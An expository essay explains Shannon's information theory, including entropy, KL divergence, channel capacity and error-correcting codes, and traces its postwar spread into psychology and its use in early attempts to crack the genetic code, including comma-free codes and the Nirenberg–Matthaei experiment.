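# Shannon's Information Theory in Biology, Linguistics, Machine Learning and AI Safety

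## What Shannon's theory says and what it assumes

Information theory is the mathematical study of the limits on storing and transmitting data. Claude Shannon founded it in 1948 with *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, in which he asked how short a message can become without loss and how much of it can get through a noisy line. He worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories, and his examples were telegraphs, telephones and television. Within a few years, biologists, psychologists and linguists were also using his formulas. His results now underlie file compression, mobile phones and digital storage, and machine learning researchers rely on his formulas too. But Shannon proved his theorems under specific assumptions that may not hold in a cell or a conversation, and in 1956 he warned other fields against using the theory's vocabulary without testing whether the theory applied.

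### The communication system

Shannon divided a communication system into five parts. An information source produces a message, such as a string of letters. A transmitter, which engineers now usually call the encoder, turns the message into a signal. The channel, such as a pair of wires or a band of radio frequencies, carries the signal, and noise may corrupt it on the way. A receiver, or decoder, reconstructs the message for the destination, the person or machine it is meant for. Warren Weaver's *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1949) applies the same scheme to speech: the speaker's brain is the source, the voice is the transmitter, the air is the channel, the ear and its nerve are the receiver, and the listener's brain is the destination.

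In Shannon's model, the source is a random process that emits symbols one after another, with probabilities that may depend on the preceding symbols. People don't write telegrams at random, but the engineer who builds the line cannot know which telegram will be sent and has only the frequencies to work with.

### Entropy, redundancy and compression

Entropy is the average uncertainty of a random quantity. For a quantity X that takes the value x with probability p(x), Shannon defined it as

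H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where the sum runs over all possible values. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, the uncertainty of one toss of a fair coin.

One of Shannon's examples is a source that emits the letters A, B, C and D independently, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Its entropy is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits per letter. A code that uses shorter codewords for more common letters can average exactly 1.75 bits per letter.

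| Letter | Probability | Shannon's code | Fixed-length code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 | 00 |
| B | 1/4 | 10 | 01 |
| C | 1/8 | 110 | 10 |
| D | 1/8 | 111 | 11 |

No code word in Shannon's column is the start of another, so the receiver can split a string of digits into letters without separators. Shannon's code uses an average of 1.75 digits per letter, compared with two for the fixed-length code.

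Four equally likely letters would have an entropy of 2 bits, the most that four symbols allow. This source has seven eighths of that entropy, and the remaining eighth is its redundancy, the part of a message that a reader could predict from the rest. Redundancy makes messages longer, but it also lets readers correct errors such as misprints. Shannon later ran an experiment to measure the redundancy of printed English.

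Shannon's source coding theorem says that no code that preserves the message can average fewer binary digits per symbol than the entropy, which is 1.75 here, and that a suitable code can come as close to the entropy as one likes. The proof counts the strings that the source is likely to emit. Four letters make 2^20,000 strings of 10,000 letters, but nearly all the strings this source emits contain about 5,000 As, 2,500 Bs and 1,250 each of C and D. There are only about 2^17,500 such strings, so numbering them takes about 17,500 binary digits, or 1.75 per letter. The unusual strings get longer labels, but they are rare enough that they hardly affect the average.

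Shannon also showed that his formula is the only one, apart from the choice of unit, that meets three reasonable requirements for a measure of uncertainty. The measure must vary smoothly with the probabilities, grow with the number of equally likely options, and give the same total whether a choice is made in one stage or two. He gave this result little weight and wrote that the real justification of the definitions would lie in their implications. Teachers still follow that order. In *CS5275 Lecture 8*, Scarlett (2025) starts with axioms and intuition, then turns to compression and communication, where the same quantities appear as limits on performance. Anyone can compute an entropy from a list of frequencies, but interpreting it as a number of digits requires a coding theorem.

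### The cost of the wrong probabilities

A code built on mistaken probabilities wastes digits. Let p be the true distribution of the data and q the distribution for which somebody designed the code. The cross-entropy

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x)

is the average number of bits needed to record data from p with the code for q. An engineer who took the four letters to be equally likely would choose the fixed-length code and use 2 bits per letter. The excess over the entropy, here 0.25 bits, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

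D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

Splitting the logarithm of the ratio into two terms gives D(p‖q) = −H(p) + H(p, q), and therefore

H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

which in the example reads 2 = 1.75 + 0.25. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. Since H(p) does not depend on q, anyone who adjusts q to lower the cross-entropy also lowers the divergence from p by the same amount. The usual training of language models works in this way.

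The divergence was added to the theory later. Gray (2026), in *Errata & Comments Entropy and Information Theory*, traces it to a 1951 article by Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, who generalized Shannon's measure for the statistical problem of telling two populations apart. It is a distance only in a loose sense, because the order of the distributions matters. If one coin is fair and another lands heads 99% of the time, recording the biased coin with a code for the fair one takes 0.92 extra bits per toss, while recording the fair coin with a code for the biased one takes 2.33. The second figure is larger because the biased coin's code has very long labels for tails, which turn up in half of the fair coin's tosses. If q gives no probability to something that happens under p, the divergence is infinite. Many authors call the divergence "relative entropy", which can be confusing because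 Shannon used that term for the ratio of a source's entropy to its maximum, the seven eighths above.

### Mutual information and channel capacity

Shannon measured the information lost to noise as the uncertainty about the message that remains after reception, which he called the equivocation and wrote as H(X|Y). In his example, a line carries 1,000 random binary digits a second, and one in a hundred arrives flipped. The equivocation is 0.081 bits per digit, so the line loses 81 bits a second and carries 919. The loss is greater than ten bits a second because the receiver does not know which ten digits are wrong. Subtracting only the wrong digits would also give a rate of 500 bits a second for a line that delivers nothing but coin tosses, since half its digits would be right by chance, whereas subtracting the equivocation gives the correct rate of zero.

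What remains after the subtraction is the mutual information between the sent digits X and the received digits Y:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y))]

Shannon called mutual information the rate of transmission. Gray credits the present name to Robert Fano, who taught what was probably the first formal course on information theory, at MIT in 1952–53. The right-hand form is a KL divergence from the actual joint distribution of X and Y to the one they would have if they were independent, so mutual information is zero when they are independent. It is also symmetric, meaning that X and Y give the same amount of information about each other, so a high value does not by itself identify a sender.

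The mutual information depends on what goes into a channel as well as on the noise. The channel capacity is its largest value over all possible inputs:

C = max I(X;Y)

For a channel that flips each binary digit independently with probability f, the best input uses 0 and 1 equally often, and the capacity is

C = 1 + f log₂ f + (1 − f) log₂ (1 − f)

If f is 11%, the second term is −0.11 × 3.18 = −0.35 and the third is −0.89 × 0.168 = −0.15, which leaves a capacity of 0.50 bits per digit, although 89% of the digits arrive intact. The capacity is zero when f is 50%. It rises back to one bit per digit when f is 100%, because a receiver who knows that every digit is wrong can invert them all.

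### Reliable messages over an unreliable channel

The obvious way to reduce errors from noise is to send each digit several times and take a majority vote. On the 11% channel, sending each digit three times cuts the error rate to 3.4%, at a third of the speed. Sending it five times cuts the rate to 1.1%, at a fifth of the speed. With this method, the error rate approaches zero only as the speed approaches zero.

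Shannon's noisy-channel coding theorem proves that, at any rate below a channel's capacity, some codes make errors as rare as one likes. Above capacity no such code exists, and the receiver's remaining uncertainty is at least the rate minus the capacity. On the channel that flips 11% of digits, sending a million bits takes slightly more than two million digits, whether the user tolerates one error in a thousand or one in a billion, provided the blocks are long enough.

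The argument again relies on counting long strings. In a block of 10,000 digits the noise flips about 1,100, and there are roughly 2^5,000 ways for this to happen, so each received block has about 2^5,000 plausible originals among the 2^10,000 possible blocks. The encoder picks only 2^4,500 blocks at random to use as code words, which gives a rate of 0.45, just under capacity. The expected number of wrong code words among the plausible originals is then 2^4,500 × 2^5,000 ÷ 2^10,000, or 2^−500, so the receiver will nearly always find only one candidate. Since random codes do this well on average, at least one particular code must do at least as well.

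Shannon conceded that building a real code by the method of this proof is generally impractical, and engineers did not come close to capacity with usable equipment until the 1990s. He gave one small example that reaches capacity exactly, using a method he credited to Richard Hamming. Suppose that noise either leaves a block of seven binary digits alone or flips exactly one of them, with all eight cases equally likely. Identifying the case takes 3 bits, so 4 of the 7 remain for the message. The message goes into positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. The encoder sets digits 4, 2 and 1 so that each of three overlapping groups, 4-5-6-7, 2-3-6-7 and 1-3-5-7, contains an even number of 1s. The receiver checks the groups in that order, writing 1 for a group that has become odd and 0 for one that is still even. Read as a binary number, the result gives the position of the flipped digit, or zero if none flipped.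 If the noise flipped digit 6, for example, the result is 110, which is six. The redundancy exactly fits only this kind of noise. If two digits in a block flipped, the same check would point to a digit that was correct.

Later processing cannot restore information that noise has removed. This follows from the data-processing inequality, I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), which holds when X influences Z only through Y. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare include the special case I(f(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y), which holds for any function f, with equality when f is one-to-one and so reversible. If a relay passes the output of the 11% channel, digit by digit, into a second channel of the same kind, the combined flip rate is 2 × 0.11 × 0.89, or 19.6%, and the capacity drops from 0.50 to 0.29 bits per digit.

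The condition that Z depends on X only through Y is essential, because a processor with separate evidence about X can add information. Processing can also make information easier to use without increasing it, as when someone who already has both the coded text and the key deciphers the text.

### The conditions of the theorems

Shannon's theorems assume known and stable probabilities. He defined entropy for events whose probabilities are known, and he assumed his sources were ergodic unless he noted an exception. In an ergodic source, any sufficiently long sample has the statistics of the whole; Weaver called such a process "a poll-taker's dream". One of Shannon's exceptions is a source that picks one of two statistical patterns at the start, with probabilities of 20% and 80%, and then keeps to it. A sample from it, however long, shows only one of the patterns. Some later compression methods,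 such as the Lempel–Ziv family, adapt to the frequencies in the data, but they too depend on lasting regularities. The noise must also have a known description, as the failure of Hamming's code after two flips shows.

The encoder and decoder must also be designed together. In Shannon's scheme for a line with continuous noise, the transmitter assigns a stretch of random waveform to each group of digits, and the receiver compares what arrives with its own copy of every waveform. Without those copies, the receiver cannot decode the signal, even though the line's capacity is the same. In a telephone network, the same engineers can specify both ends, but nobody specified them in a living cell, so a researcher has to find out whether they match.

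Only long blocks approach Shannon's limits, and both the sender and the receiver have to wait while a block fills up. The biased coin's tosses carry 0.081 bits each, but a code that handles them one at a time needs at least one digit per toss. To get near the entropy, a code has to encode many tosses together. On a noisy channel, short blocks are also risky because the number of flips varies more in proportion to the block's length. In 1,000 digits on the 11% channel, the number of flips commonly differs from the expected 110 by about ten, and ten extra flips multiply the number of noise patterns by about 700 million. Near capacity, that is enough to cause frequent mistakes. An animal or a machine that must react at once to a brief signal therefore cannot count on the channel's full capacity.

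Finally, somebody has to decide in advance what counts as an error. For letters and digits, Shannon tacitly counted each wrong symbol as an error. Exact reproduction of sound and pictures would take infinite capacity, so he introduced a function ρ(x, y) that scores how undesirable it is to receive y when the source sent x. The required rate is then the smallest mutual information between x and y that keeps the average score within an agreed limit. For example, a record of fair coin tosses takes one bit per toss if it has to be exact, but only half a bit if the user accepts 11% wrong entries. Shannon observed that for speech, the structure of the ear and brain implicitly fixes the score, and that enough experiments could in principle determine it. The mathematics gives the minimum rate for any ρ but doesn't determine which ρ to use.

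### Why Shannon set meaning aside

Shannon granted that messages often have meaning but called this irrelevant to the engineering problem. A communication system has to work for every message the source might select, because nobody knows which one it will be when the system is designed. Only the set of possible messages and their frequencies matter to the designer. Weaver gave the example of a source that can send only two messages, the text of the King James Bible or the word "Yes". A single binary digit is enough to identify the sender's choice, because the receiver already has both texts. Information in this sense is a property of the whole situation of choice, not of any single message. A source of random letters has more information per letter than a source of poems.

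Weaver did not want to leave the matter there. He distinguished three levels of communication problem:

- Level A, the technical problem: how accurately the symbols arrive.
- Level B, the semantic problem: how precisely the symbols convey the intended meaning.
- Level C, the effectiveness problem: how far the received meaning affects conduct in the desired way.

Shannon's theorems concern Level A. Weaver argued that any limit there also binds Levels B and C, because they can use only the symbols that get through. The argument is sound, and the data-processing inequality makes it exact when the receiver has no other evidence about what the sender meant. Weaver also claimed that the theory of Level A is to a significant degree a theory of the other two levels, but he supported this only with suggestions. He imagined a "semantic receiver" that decodes the message a second time, "semantic noise"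 that distorts its meaning, and an audience with a capacity that a speaker can overload. He defined none of these mathematically, and he argued for the effect of overloading "by direct analogy". To measure semantic noise in Shannon's sense, someone would have to list the possible meanings, find out how often each occurs and decide what counts as a misunderstanding.

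## How the theory spread after 1948, and Shannon's objection

Shannon's article appeared in the *Bell System Technical Journal*, which few people outside communications engineering read. Weaver brought the theory to a wider public. He directed the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences division from 1932 to 1955, which gave him considerable influence over basic research in the United States and abroad, according to the US National Library of Medicine.

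*Building a Bandwagon*, a chapter of Jimmy Soni and Rob Goodman's biography of Shannon, describes how Weaver's essay became a book. Early in 1949 Weaver sent the head of the foundation a layman's version of the theory. He showed it to Louis Ridenour, a dean at the University of Illinois, who passed it to Wilbur Schramm, head of the university's Institute for Communications Research. Schramm wanted credibility for the new field of communication studies, and Ridenour wanted the university to buy a computer. Schramm also oversaw the university's press, which published Weaver's essay and Shannon's article together later that year. The book sold 6,000 copies in four years and more than 51,000 by 1990. By 1952 the university had its computer and a large federal contract to study "communication theory".

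Weaver told Ridenour that his own contribution was "infinitesimal as compared with Shannon's", but his essay strongly influenced how people used the theory. In *What Is Information Theory a Theory Of?* (2004), the historian Ronald Kline found that many researchers who applied the theory to meaning relied on Weaver's claim that the theory of Level A is largely a theory of the other levels too.

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, encouraged the same reading. His *Cybernetics* (1948) treated control and communication in animals and machines as a single subject, and it contained a measure of information that matched Shannon's except for its sign. In a letter to Wiener that Kline quotes, Shannon explained that he took a choice from a larger set to produce more information, while Wiener took a larger set to mean less knowledge of the situation and so less information. Both men thought the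 difference unimportant. But in a popular 1950 book, Wiener equated the amount of information in a message with its "amount of meaning", which Shannon's definition does not allow.

The Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation sponsored ten conferences on cybernetics between 1946 and 1953, where mathematicians and engineers met physiologists, psychiatrists and anthropologists. Shannon spoke in 1950 on the redundancy of English. In the contents list from the publisher Les presses du réel, his talk appears between the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider's, on how far speech can be distorted and remain intelligible, and the anthropologist Margaret Mead's, on learning languages. At the following year's meeting Shannon remarked that the word "information" was perhaps "causing more trouble in this connection than it is worth", although he couldn't think of a better one. By 1955 the subject had no clear boundaries.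 After a London symposium that covered physics, hearing, psychology and machine translation, Shannon's colleague David Slepian reported that the best definition of information theory he could get there was "the sort of material on this program".

The general public heard about the theory in December 1953, when *Fortune* magazine ran a long article by its technology editor, Francis Bello. In *TMI*, another chapter of the biography, Soni and Goodman write that Shannon praised the draft but objected to its opening, which compared the theory to relativity and quantum theory. Shannon wrote that information theory was "not in the same league" and asked for a more modest version. Bello gave more credit to Wiener and others but kept the comparison. He also suggested that peace and military security might depend more on applications of information theory than on those of Einstein's famous equation.

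Engineers were meanwhile unsure how far their subject extended. Louis de Rosa, who chaired the information theory group of the Institute of Radio Engineers, used *In which fields do we graze?* (1955) to ask its members where the boundaries should lie. Some wanted to extend the theorems to psychology and biology. Others wanted to keep to radio, electronics and wire communication and drop even computers and television.

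### "The Bandwagon"

Shannon replied in the group's journal the next year with *The Bandwagon* (Shannon, 1956), a piece of fewer than 600 words. He wrote that the theory had "perhaps been ballooned to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments", partly because it was connected with fashionable subjects such as computing and automation, and partly because it was new. He considered it a valuable tool but no panacea, even for communication engineers. He warned that its "somewhat artificial prosperity" could collapse overnight once people realized that a few exciting words like information, entropy and redundancy do not solve all their problems.

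Shannon advised researchers in other fields to first understand the mathematics and its use in communication, because the main results point in "a very specific direction" that may have no relevance to psychology or economics. They should then form hypotheses and test them. For example, if a human being sometimes acts like an ideal decoder, Shannon wrote, that is "an experimental and not a mathematical fact", and researchers have to test it in a wide variety of situations.

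An ideal decoder uses the code and the statistics of the noise to pick the most likely message given the signal it received. We can calculate how often such a decoder will make mistakes at each level of noise, but only an experiment can show whether people listening to speech through static make mistakes equally often. If they make more, the claim that people decode ideally is false, though the theorem still holds. Even if they match the prediction in one task, they may fall short in another, such as hearing unfamiliar words, so Shannon asked for tests in many situations.

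Shannon's limits are easier to apply in new fields than his ideal decoder is. A channel's capacity limits every receiver, so a researcher doesn't have to show that the receiver is ideal. But the researcher still has to show that the system is a channel in Shannon's sense, with noise that has stable and measurable statistics.

Shannon expected many of the theory's concepts to prove useful in other fields and called some of the results so far "quite promising". But he rejected the idea that an application could consist of "translating words to a new domain". He was at least as critical of his fellow engineers, writing that the subject had been "sold, if not oversold" and asking them for a few first-rate research papers instead of many half-finished ones.

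Wiener disagreed in the same journal in June 1956. In the passage that Monoskop's *Information theory* reproduces, he asked for a return to the general statistical concept of communication and objected to making the measure of information "the single dominant idea of all". Other engineers took Shannon's side. In *Two Famous Papers*, Elias (1958) mocked a paper that he said many authors had already written, under the generic title "Information Theory, Photosynthesis and Religion". Its author notices that a field such as psychology, genetics or business organization shares a vocabulary with information theory, announces that the field now has a scientific basis, and leaves the details to the people who work in it. Elias proposed that such an author spend several years in "intensive mutual education" with a competent psychologist.

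Soni and Goodman write that these editorials had the intended effect. Kline's evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that the editorials tightened the boundaries of the engineers' own community. Psychologists went on using the theory well into the 1960s.

### Psychology as a test case

Psychologists were among the first outsiders to take up the theory. George Miller, one of them, joked that a few colleagues were dropping words like "noise" and "channel capacity" into surprising contexts, as if they had a new slant on some of the oldest problems in the field. Psychologists also used the theory to make measurements. In a typical experiment, a listener heard one tone at a time from a known set and had to say which it was. The experimenter treated the listener as a channel, counted how often each tone led to each answer, and calculated the mutual information between tones and answers.

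Miller collected such results in a 1956 paper, "The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two". Listeners rarely confused two or three tones of different pitch. As the set grew, they made more mistakes, and the mutual information levelled off at about 2.5 bits, equivalent to identifying about six tones perfectly. This limit looked like a channel capacity, and judgments of loudness and taste levelled off at similar values.

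Miller then turned to memory span, the longest list that a person can repeat right after hearing it. People could repeat about nine binary digits, which carry 9 bits, and about five words from a set of 1,000, which carry about 50. If memory had a fixed capacity in bits, they would have remembered far fewer words. The limit depended mainly on the number of items, which Miller called chunks, so the best-known paper to apply Shannon's measure to the mind also showed that the bit was the wrong unit for memory span. People could also learn to put more into each chunk. The psychologist Sidney Smith stretched his own span to about forty binary digits by recoding groups of them as single numbers.

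Reaction times went through a similar rise and fall. In 1952 William Edmund Hick had people press a key to show which of several lamps had lit up. He found that the average time grew with the logarithm of the number of lamps, n, roughly as

T = K log₂(n + 1)

where K is a constant and the added 1 allows for uncertainty about whether any lamp will light at all. Doubling the number of lamps therefore adds roughly the same delay each time. Ray Hyman found the next year that average times also followed the entropy when some lights came on more often than others. It seemed that people took in information at a constant rate.

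Exceptions soon appeared. In 1959 J. A. Leonard had people press whichever key vibrated under their fingers. They took no longer with eight keys than with two, although the entropy rose from 1 bit to 3, so entropy alone could not determine reaction time. Donald Laming published the most ambitious information theory of reaction times in 1968, but later concluded from unpublished results that the idea was hopeless. When psychologists tested the hypothesis of a constant rate in many situations, as Shannon had asked, it failed.

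Some of the work was never tested. John Pierce, a Bell Labs engineer who had read a great deal of it by 1961, dismissed much of it as "a mere association of new terms with old and vague ideas" (quoted in Mind Hacks, *information theory and psychology*, 2016).

The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who had attended a weekly seminar on information theory at MIT in the early 1950s, looked back in 2003 and asked why so little of it had lasted. He accepted Laming's point that Shannon's capacity applies to long coded blocks, whereas a person in an experiment usually responds to one signal at a time. But he thought a bigger problem was that entropy depends only on the probabilities of the alternatives, so it stays the same if their labels are swapped. This doesn't matter to an engineer, who doesn't care which signal stands for which message, but the tones in an experiment are higher or lower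 and louder or softer, and these relations affect how people respond. When two successive tones are close in loudness or pitch, the responses to them are strongly correlated, and when the tones are far apart the correlation nearly disappears. In a memory test, people link items that remind them of one another. With only two alternatives there are few relations to ignore, and Luce noted that a related statistical theory of how people detect faint signals had succeeded in that case.

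Luce's objection works well against entropy and mutual information used alone. It is weaker against Shannon's theory as a whole, because the function ρ, which scores how bad it is to receive one thing in place of another, can represent similarity. But psychologists have to measure those scores before they can use ρ, and most of the early work skipped that step. *From Efficient Coding to Information Gain*, an overview of models of human decision making, also attributes the decline to the difficulty of quantifying how people perceive uncertainty and of relating uncertainty to how much they care about the outcomes. The debate has since reopened, with Zaslavsky (2024) reconsidering Luce's argument in *Whatever Happened to Information Theory in Psychology?* using models that include a representation of meaning.

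### Results or prestige

Historians disagree about why the theory spread so widely. Pierce (1973), in *The Early Days of Information Theory*, gave an insider's account, treating Shannon's theorems as central and most papers on the subject up to 1950 as irrelevant to them. Aspray (1985), in *Scientific Conceptualization of Information*, described a broader movement in which Shannon, Wiener, Alan Turing, John von Neumann and others drew logic, physics, psychology and engineering together around a shared concept of information. Both explained the spread mainly by the ideas themselves.

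Others explain the theory's spread by funding and politics. In *The Historiographic Conceptualization of Information* (2008), Geoghegan surveyed this literature and connected Shannon's fame with Americans' trust in military-funded science after the war. He discussed Steve Heims's argument, made in a history of the Macy conferences, that Cold War politics and funding helped make the new vocabulary attractive to social scientists. In his dissertation, *The Cybernetic Apparatus* (2012), Geoghegan argued that programs at the Rockefeller Foundation and MIT shaped the attempts of the linguist Roman Jakobson and the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss to turn their fields into sciences of communication.

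The timing supports the second group. Communications engineers were themselves skeptical in the 1950s, and Kline dates their first successful applications of the theory, in space and computer communications, to the late 1960s. Bello and many others were therefore praising the theory more than a decade before engineers successfully applied it in the field it was made for.

Kline studied library research, whose practitioners hoped the theory would make their field a "true science". One of them, Calvin Mooers, sold working systems that used random codes like Shannon's to sort notched cards describing documents. Kline found that most other applications up to 1970 produced little. Pranas Zunde, who had himself applied entropy to library indexes, conceded in 1981 that the theory had made little impact on the field.

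Soviet scientists had the same mathematics but worked under different institutions. Monoskop records that the editor of the 1953 Russian translation of Shannon's article removed the words "information", "communication" and "mathematical", and assured readers that Shannon's entropy had nothing to do with the entropy of physics. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov had used statistics to defend Mendel's genetics in 1940 and come under political attack for it. He then avoided the life sciences and advised his students to do the same. Geoghegan, citing Slava Gerovitch's history, reports that Soviet information theory made solid progress for most of two decades without the biological applications that were common in America. Politics and institutions therefore explain much of where people tried the theory, but the failed experiments better explain why American psychologists, who had funding and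 prestige, gave most of it up.

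## The genetic code as a problem in coding

Proteins do most of the chemical work in a cell. Each is a chain of amino acids in a fixed order, and about twenty kinds of amino acid occur in proteins. DNA is a chain of only four kinds of unit, the bases A, C, G and T. In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick worked out its double-stranded structure, in which the bases can follow one another along a strand in any order. That order could therefore determine the order of the amino acids in a protein, but nobody knew how.

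In a letter of October 1953, quoted in *'Genetic Coding' Reconsidered* (Stegmann, 2015), the cosmologist George Gamow asked how a long number written with four digits (the bases of DNA) could determine a word in a twenty-letter alphabet (the amino acids of a protein). Single bases could specify only four amino acids and pairs only sixteen, so code words of equal length need at least three bases. But there are 64 triplets, so a theory of the code had to explain why cells used only twenty amino acids.

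Gamow noticed diamond-shaped holes between the bases of the double helix. Edge's *Beautiful, Elegant, And … Absolutely Wrong* reports that Gamow counted twenty kinds, one for each amino acid. Neighbouring holes shared bases, so the triplets overlapped, and two adjacent amino acids depended on only four bases. Four bases can form 256 strings, but twenty amino acids can form 400 ordered pairs, so many pairs could never occur. *Genetic Coding* (Golomb, 1962) credits Sydney Brenner with showing that real proteins contain too many different pairs for any overlapping triplet code.

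Gamow and Martynas Yčas also tried a code in which the order of the bases within a triplet made no difference. This leaves four triplets of a single base, twelve combinations of two bases and four of three, which again makes twenty. Golomb, a mathematician who worked on the problem, called it a "persistent curse" that almost any arbitrary constraint would turn 64 into 20. *The Roots of Bioinformatics* notes that Gamow's first list of twenty amino acids had some wrong entries and omitted some right ones, so even the target was uncertain. A scheme that produced twenty therefore had little evidence in its favour until it predicted something else.

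### Estimating an organism in bits

At the University of Illinois, Henry Quastler was using Shannon's theory more directly, to measure how much information an organism contains. Quastler was a radiologist from Vienna who studied radiation damage, and he had worked on the question with the physicist Sidney Dancoff until Dancoff died in 1951. Their joint paper appeared in *Essays on the Use of Information Theory in Biology* (1953), which Quastler edited. The book's introduction, reproduced in Information Philosopher's *Information Theory in Biology*, describes most of the papers as counts and measures and only a few as attempting anything further.

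Dancoff and Quastler based their estimates on the number of atoms in a human body and on the molecules in a germ cell. According to Hoffman's 1955 review of the volume, they estimated that a germ cell contains as much essential information as ten million printed pages, or 10^11 bits at roughly 10,000 bits a page. The human genome has about three billion bases, which can hold at most two bits each, or about six billion bits. If the essential information is in the DNA sequence, the estimate was more than ten times too high.

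Other ways of counting gave even larger discrepancies. In 1955 Morowitz calculated 4.6 × 10^10 bits for a typical bacterial cell, about 5,000 times what the DNA of the bacterium *E. coli* can hold. He counted the order in the whole cell, including the arrangement of its molecules. Neither number is simply wrong, because entropy depends on which alternatives are counted, and the researcher has to choose them.

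Dancoff and Quastler also asked how many errors an organism could tolerate. They assumed that copying errors are inevitable and that some checking process in the gene limits them. They then proposed that an organism grows fastest when it makes as many errors as it can survive. The tolerable error rate depends on the amount of information. If a single wrong symbol were fatal, an organism with n symbols could tolerate a rate of only about one error in n, so overestimating n tenfold would make the estimated rate ten times too low. The actual rate was also hard to observe because, as Hoffman pointed out, organisms with fatal errors die and leave nothing to count. Dancoff and Quastler admitted that their figures were extremely coarse but considered them "better than no estimate at all".

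### A code without commas

The best-known theory of the code led to a prediction that could be tested in a laboratory. Crick, Griffith and Orgel presented the theory in *Comma-less Codes* (1956), a note for Gamow's RNA Tie Club, a discussion group of about twenty scientists, and then published it as *Codes Without Commas* (1957). They wanted to know how a cell could find where each triplet begins. The string ATGCGA, for example, contains the triplets ATG and CGA, but starting one base late gives TGC, and starting two bases late gives GCG.

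A cell might start at one end and count off the bases in threes. Crick and his colleagues mentioned this possibility, found no evidence for or against it, and developed another. They supposed that some triplets stand for amino acids while the rest are "nonsense", and that reading from the wrong starting point always gives nonsense. This has to hold for any two code words side by side, because it seemed that any amino acid could follow any other.

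These assumptions limit the number of code words in two steps:

- A triplet of identical bases cannot be a code word. If AAA were one, the message AAAAAA would also contain AAA in the wrong positions. This excludes 4 of the 64 triplets.
- The other 60 fall into 20 groups of three rotations, such as AAC, ACA and CAA. If AAC is a code word, AACAAC is a possible message, and it contains ACA and CAA in the wrong positions. Each group can therefore supply at most one code word.

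The maximum is therefore no more than twenty, though such a limit cannot always be reached. The same argument gives a limit of six for two-letter words from four letters, but Crick and his colleagues found that only five are possible. For triplets, they reached the limit by accepting every triplet whose middle base is later in the alphabet than its first and whose last base is no later than its middle one.

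| Middle base | First base | Last base | Code words |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | A or C | 2 |
| G | A or C | A, C or G | 6 |
| T | A, C or G | A, C, G or T | 12 |

The rule prevents misreading when any code word xyz is followed by any code word uvw. Reading one base late gives yzu, which could be a code word only if z came after y, and the rule forbids that. Reading two bases late gives zuv, which could be a code word only if v did not come after u, but v must come after u because it is the middle base of uvw. The maximum is therefore exactly twenty.

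Little of this elegant mathematics is Shannon's, since it involves no probabilities, noise or entropy. Golomb, who generalized the result with Basil Gordon and Lloyd Welch, wrote in a 2001 review for *American Scientist* that the work required no information theory and that Leonhard Euler could have done it in the 18th century. The coding analogy contributed only the question of how a reader keeps its place. Still, Crick and his colleagues did what Shannon asked of people in other fields by stating a hypothesis precisely enough for an experiment to refute it. They called it "a nice problem" and claimed only that it might conceivably have some biological importance.

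### How experiments refuted the code

The scheme rules out long runs of one base. Any five consecutive bases include a complete code word, so a run of five identical bases would contain a word made of one base repeated three times, which the scheme forbids. Golomb and Welch proved that a code with all twenty words also rules out runs of four. Biochemists then found runs of four and five in nature.

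Nirenberg and Matthaei ran the decisive experiment in 1961 at the US National Institutes of Health and reported it that year in *The Dependence of Cell-Free Protein Synthesis in E. coli upon Naturally Occurring or Synthetic Polyribonucleotides*. They ground up *E. coli* bacteria and removed the debris, which left a fluid that could still make protein. They used an enzyme to destroy the bacteria's own DNA, then added amino acids, including radioactive phenylalanine, and an artificial strand of RNA. Cells copy DNA into RNA before making protein, and RNA uses the base U where DNA uses T. The artificial strand contained only U.

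Adding the U strand raised the protein's radioactivity from 44 to 39,800 counts per minute per milligram. Strands made only of A or only of C gave 50 and 38, about the same as the background, so phenylalanine needed this particular sequence to enter the protein, not just any RNA. Adding the A strand together with the U strand reduced the count to 60, because the two strands wound around each other and the U strand was no longer single.

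In a triplet code, the result means that UUU codes for phenylalanine. A comma-free code cannot contain UUU, because a word made of one repeated letter is ambiguous when repeated, whether it has three letters or six. The refutation therefore doesn't depend on the length of code words, which the experiment did not establish. The same result counted against Golomb's earlier proposal, a comma-free code of 24 six-letter words that could also correct errors.

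Late in 1961 Crick reported experiments with viruses that infect bacteria. They indicated that the cell starts at a fixed point and reads three bases at a time, a possibility the 1956 note had set aside. The cell also uses all 64 triplets, 61 to specify amino acids and three to mark the end of a protein. Researchers later found weaker "circular" codes within the real one, which *A role for circular code properties in translation* describes as a way to recover the reading position, but these are only subsets of the 64 triplets and do not restore Crick's scheme.

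### What the spare triplets do

A triplet can carry up to 6 bits, but a choice among twenty amino acids needs at most 4.3 bits, so the real code has redundancy. Unlike Hamming's code, it does not use this redundancy to correct errors. When a base in a gene changes, the result is another valid triplet, and the cell reads it without any sign of error.

The redundancy instead makes many errors harmless. Each of the 61 amino-acid triplets can undergo nine single-base changes, for a total of 549. Of these, 134 leave the amino acid the same, and 126 of those are in the third base. Many other changes substitute a chemically similar amino acid. Changing the last base of UUU gives phenylalanine again or leucine, while changing the first gives leucine, isoleucine or valine, all hydrophobic like phenylalanine. The protection is far from complete. In sickle-cell anaemia, a change to the middle base of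 one triplet replaces glutamic acid with valine at one place in haemoglobin. Crick noted in *On Protein Synthesis* (1958) that people who inherit this change from both parents usually die before adulthood, although it alters only one amino acid in about 300.

In *The Genetic Code Is One in a Million* (1998), Stephen Freeland and Laurence Hurst compared the genetic code with a million random alternatives to find out whether it limits the damage from errors better than chance would. They kept the real code's groups of synonymous triplets and its stop signals, and shuffled the twenty amino acids among the groups. For each code, they calculated the average squared change in polar requirement (a measure of an amino acid's affinity for water) caused by single-base errors, giving more weight to the errors that biochemists had found to be more common. Only one of the million random codes did better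 than the real one. In a 1991 test by David Haig and Hurst, which treated all errors as equally likely, two of 10,000 random codes had done better.

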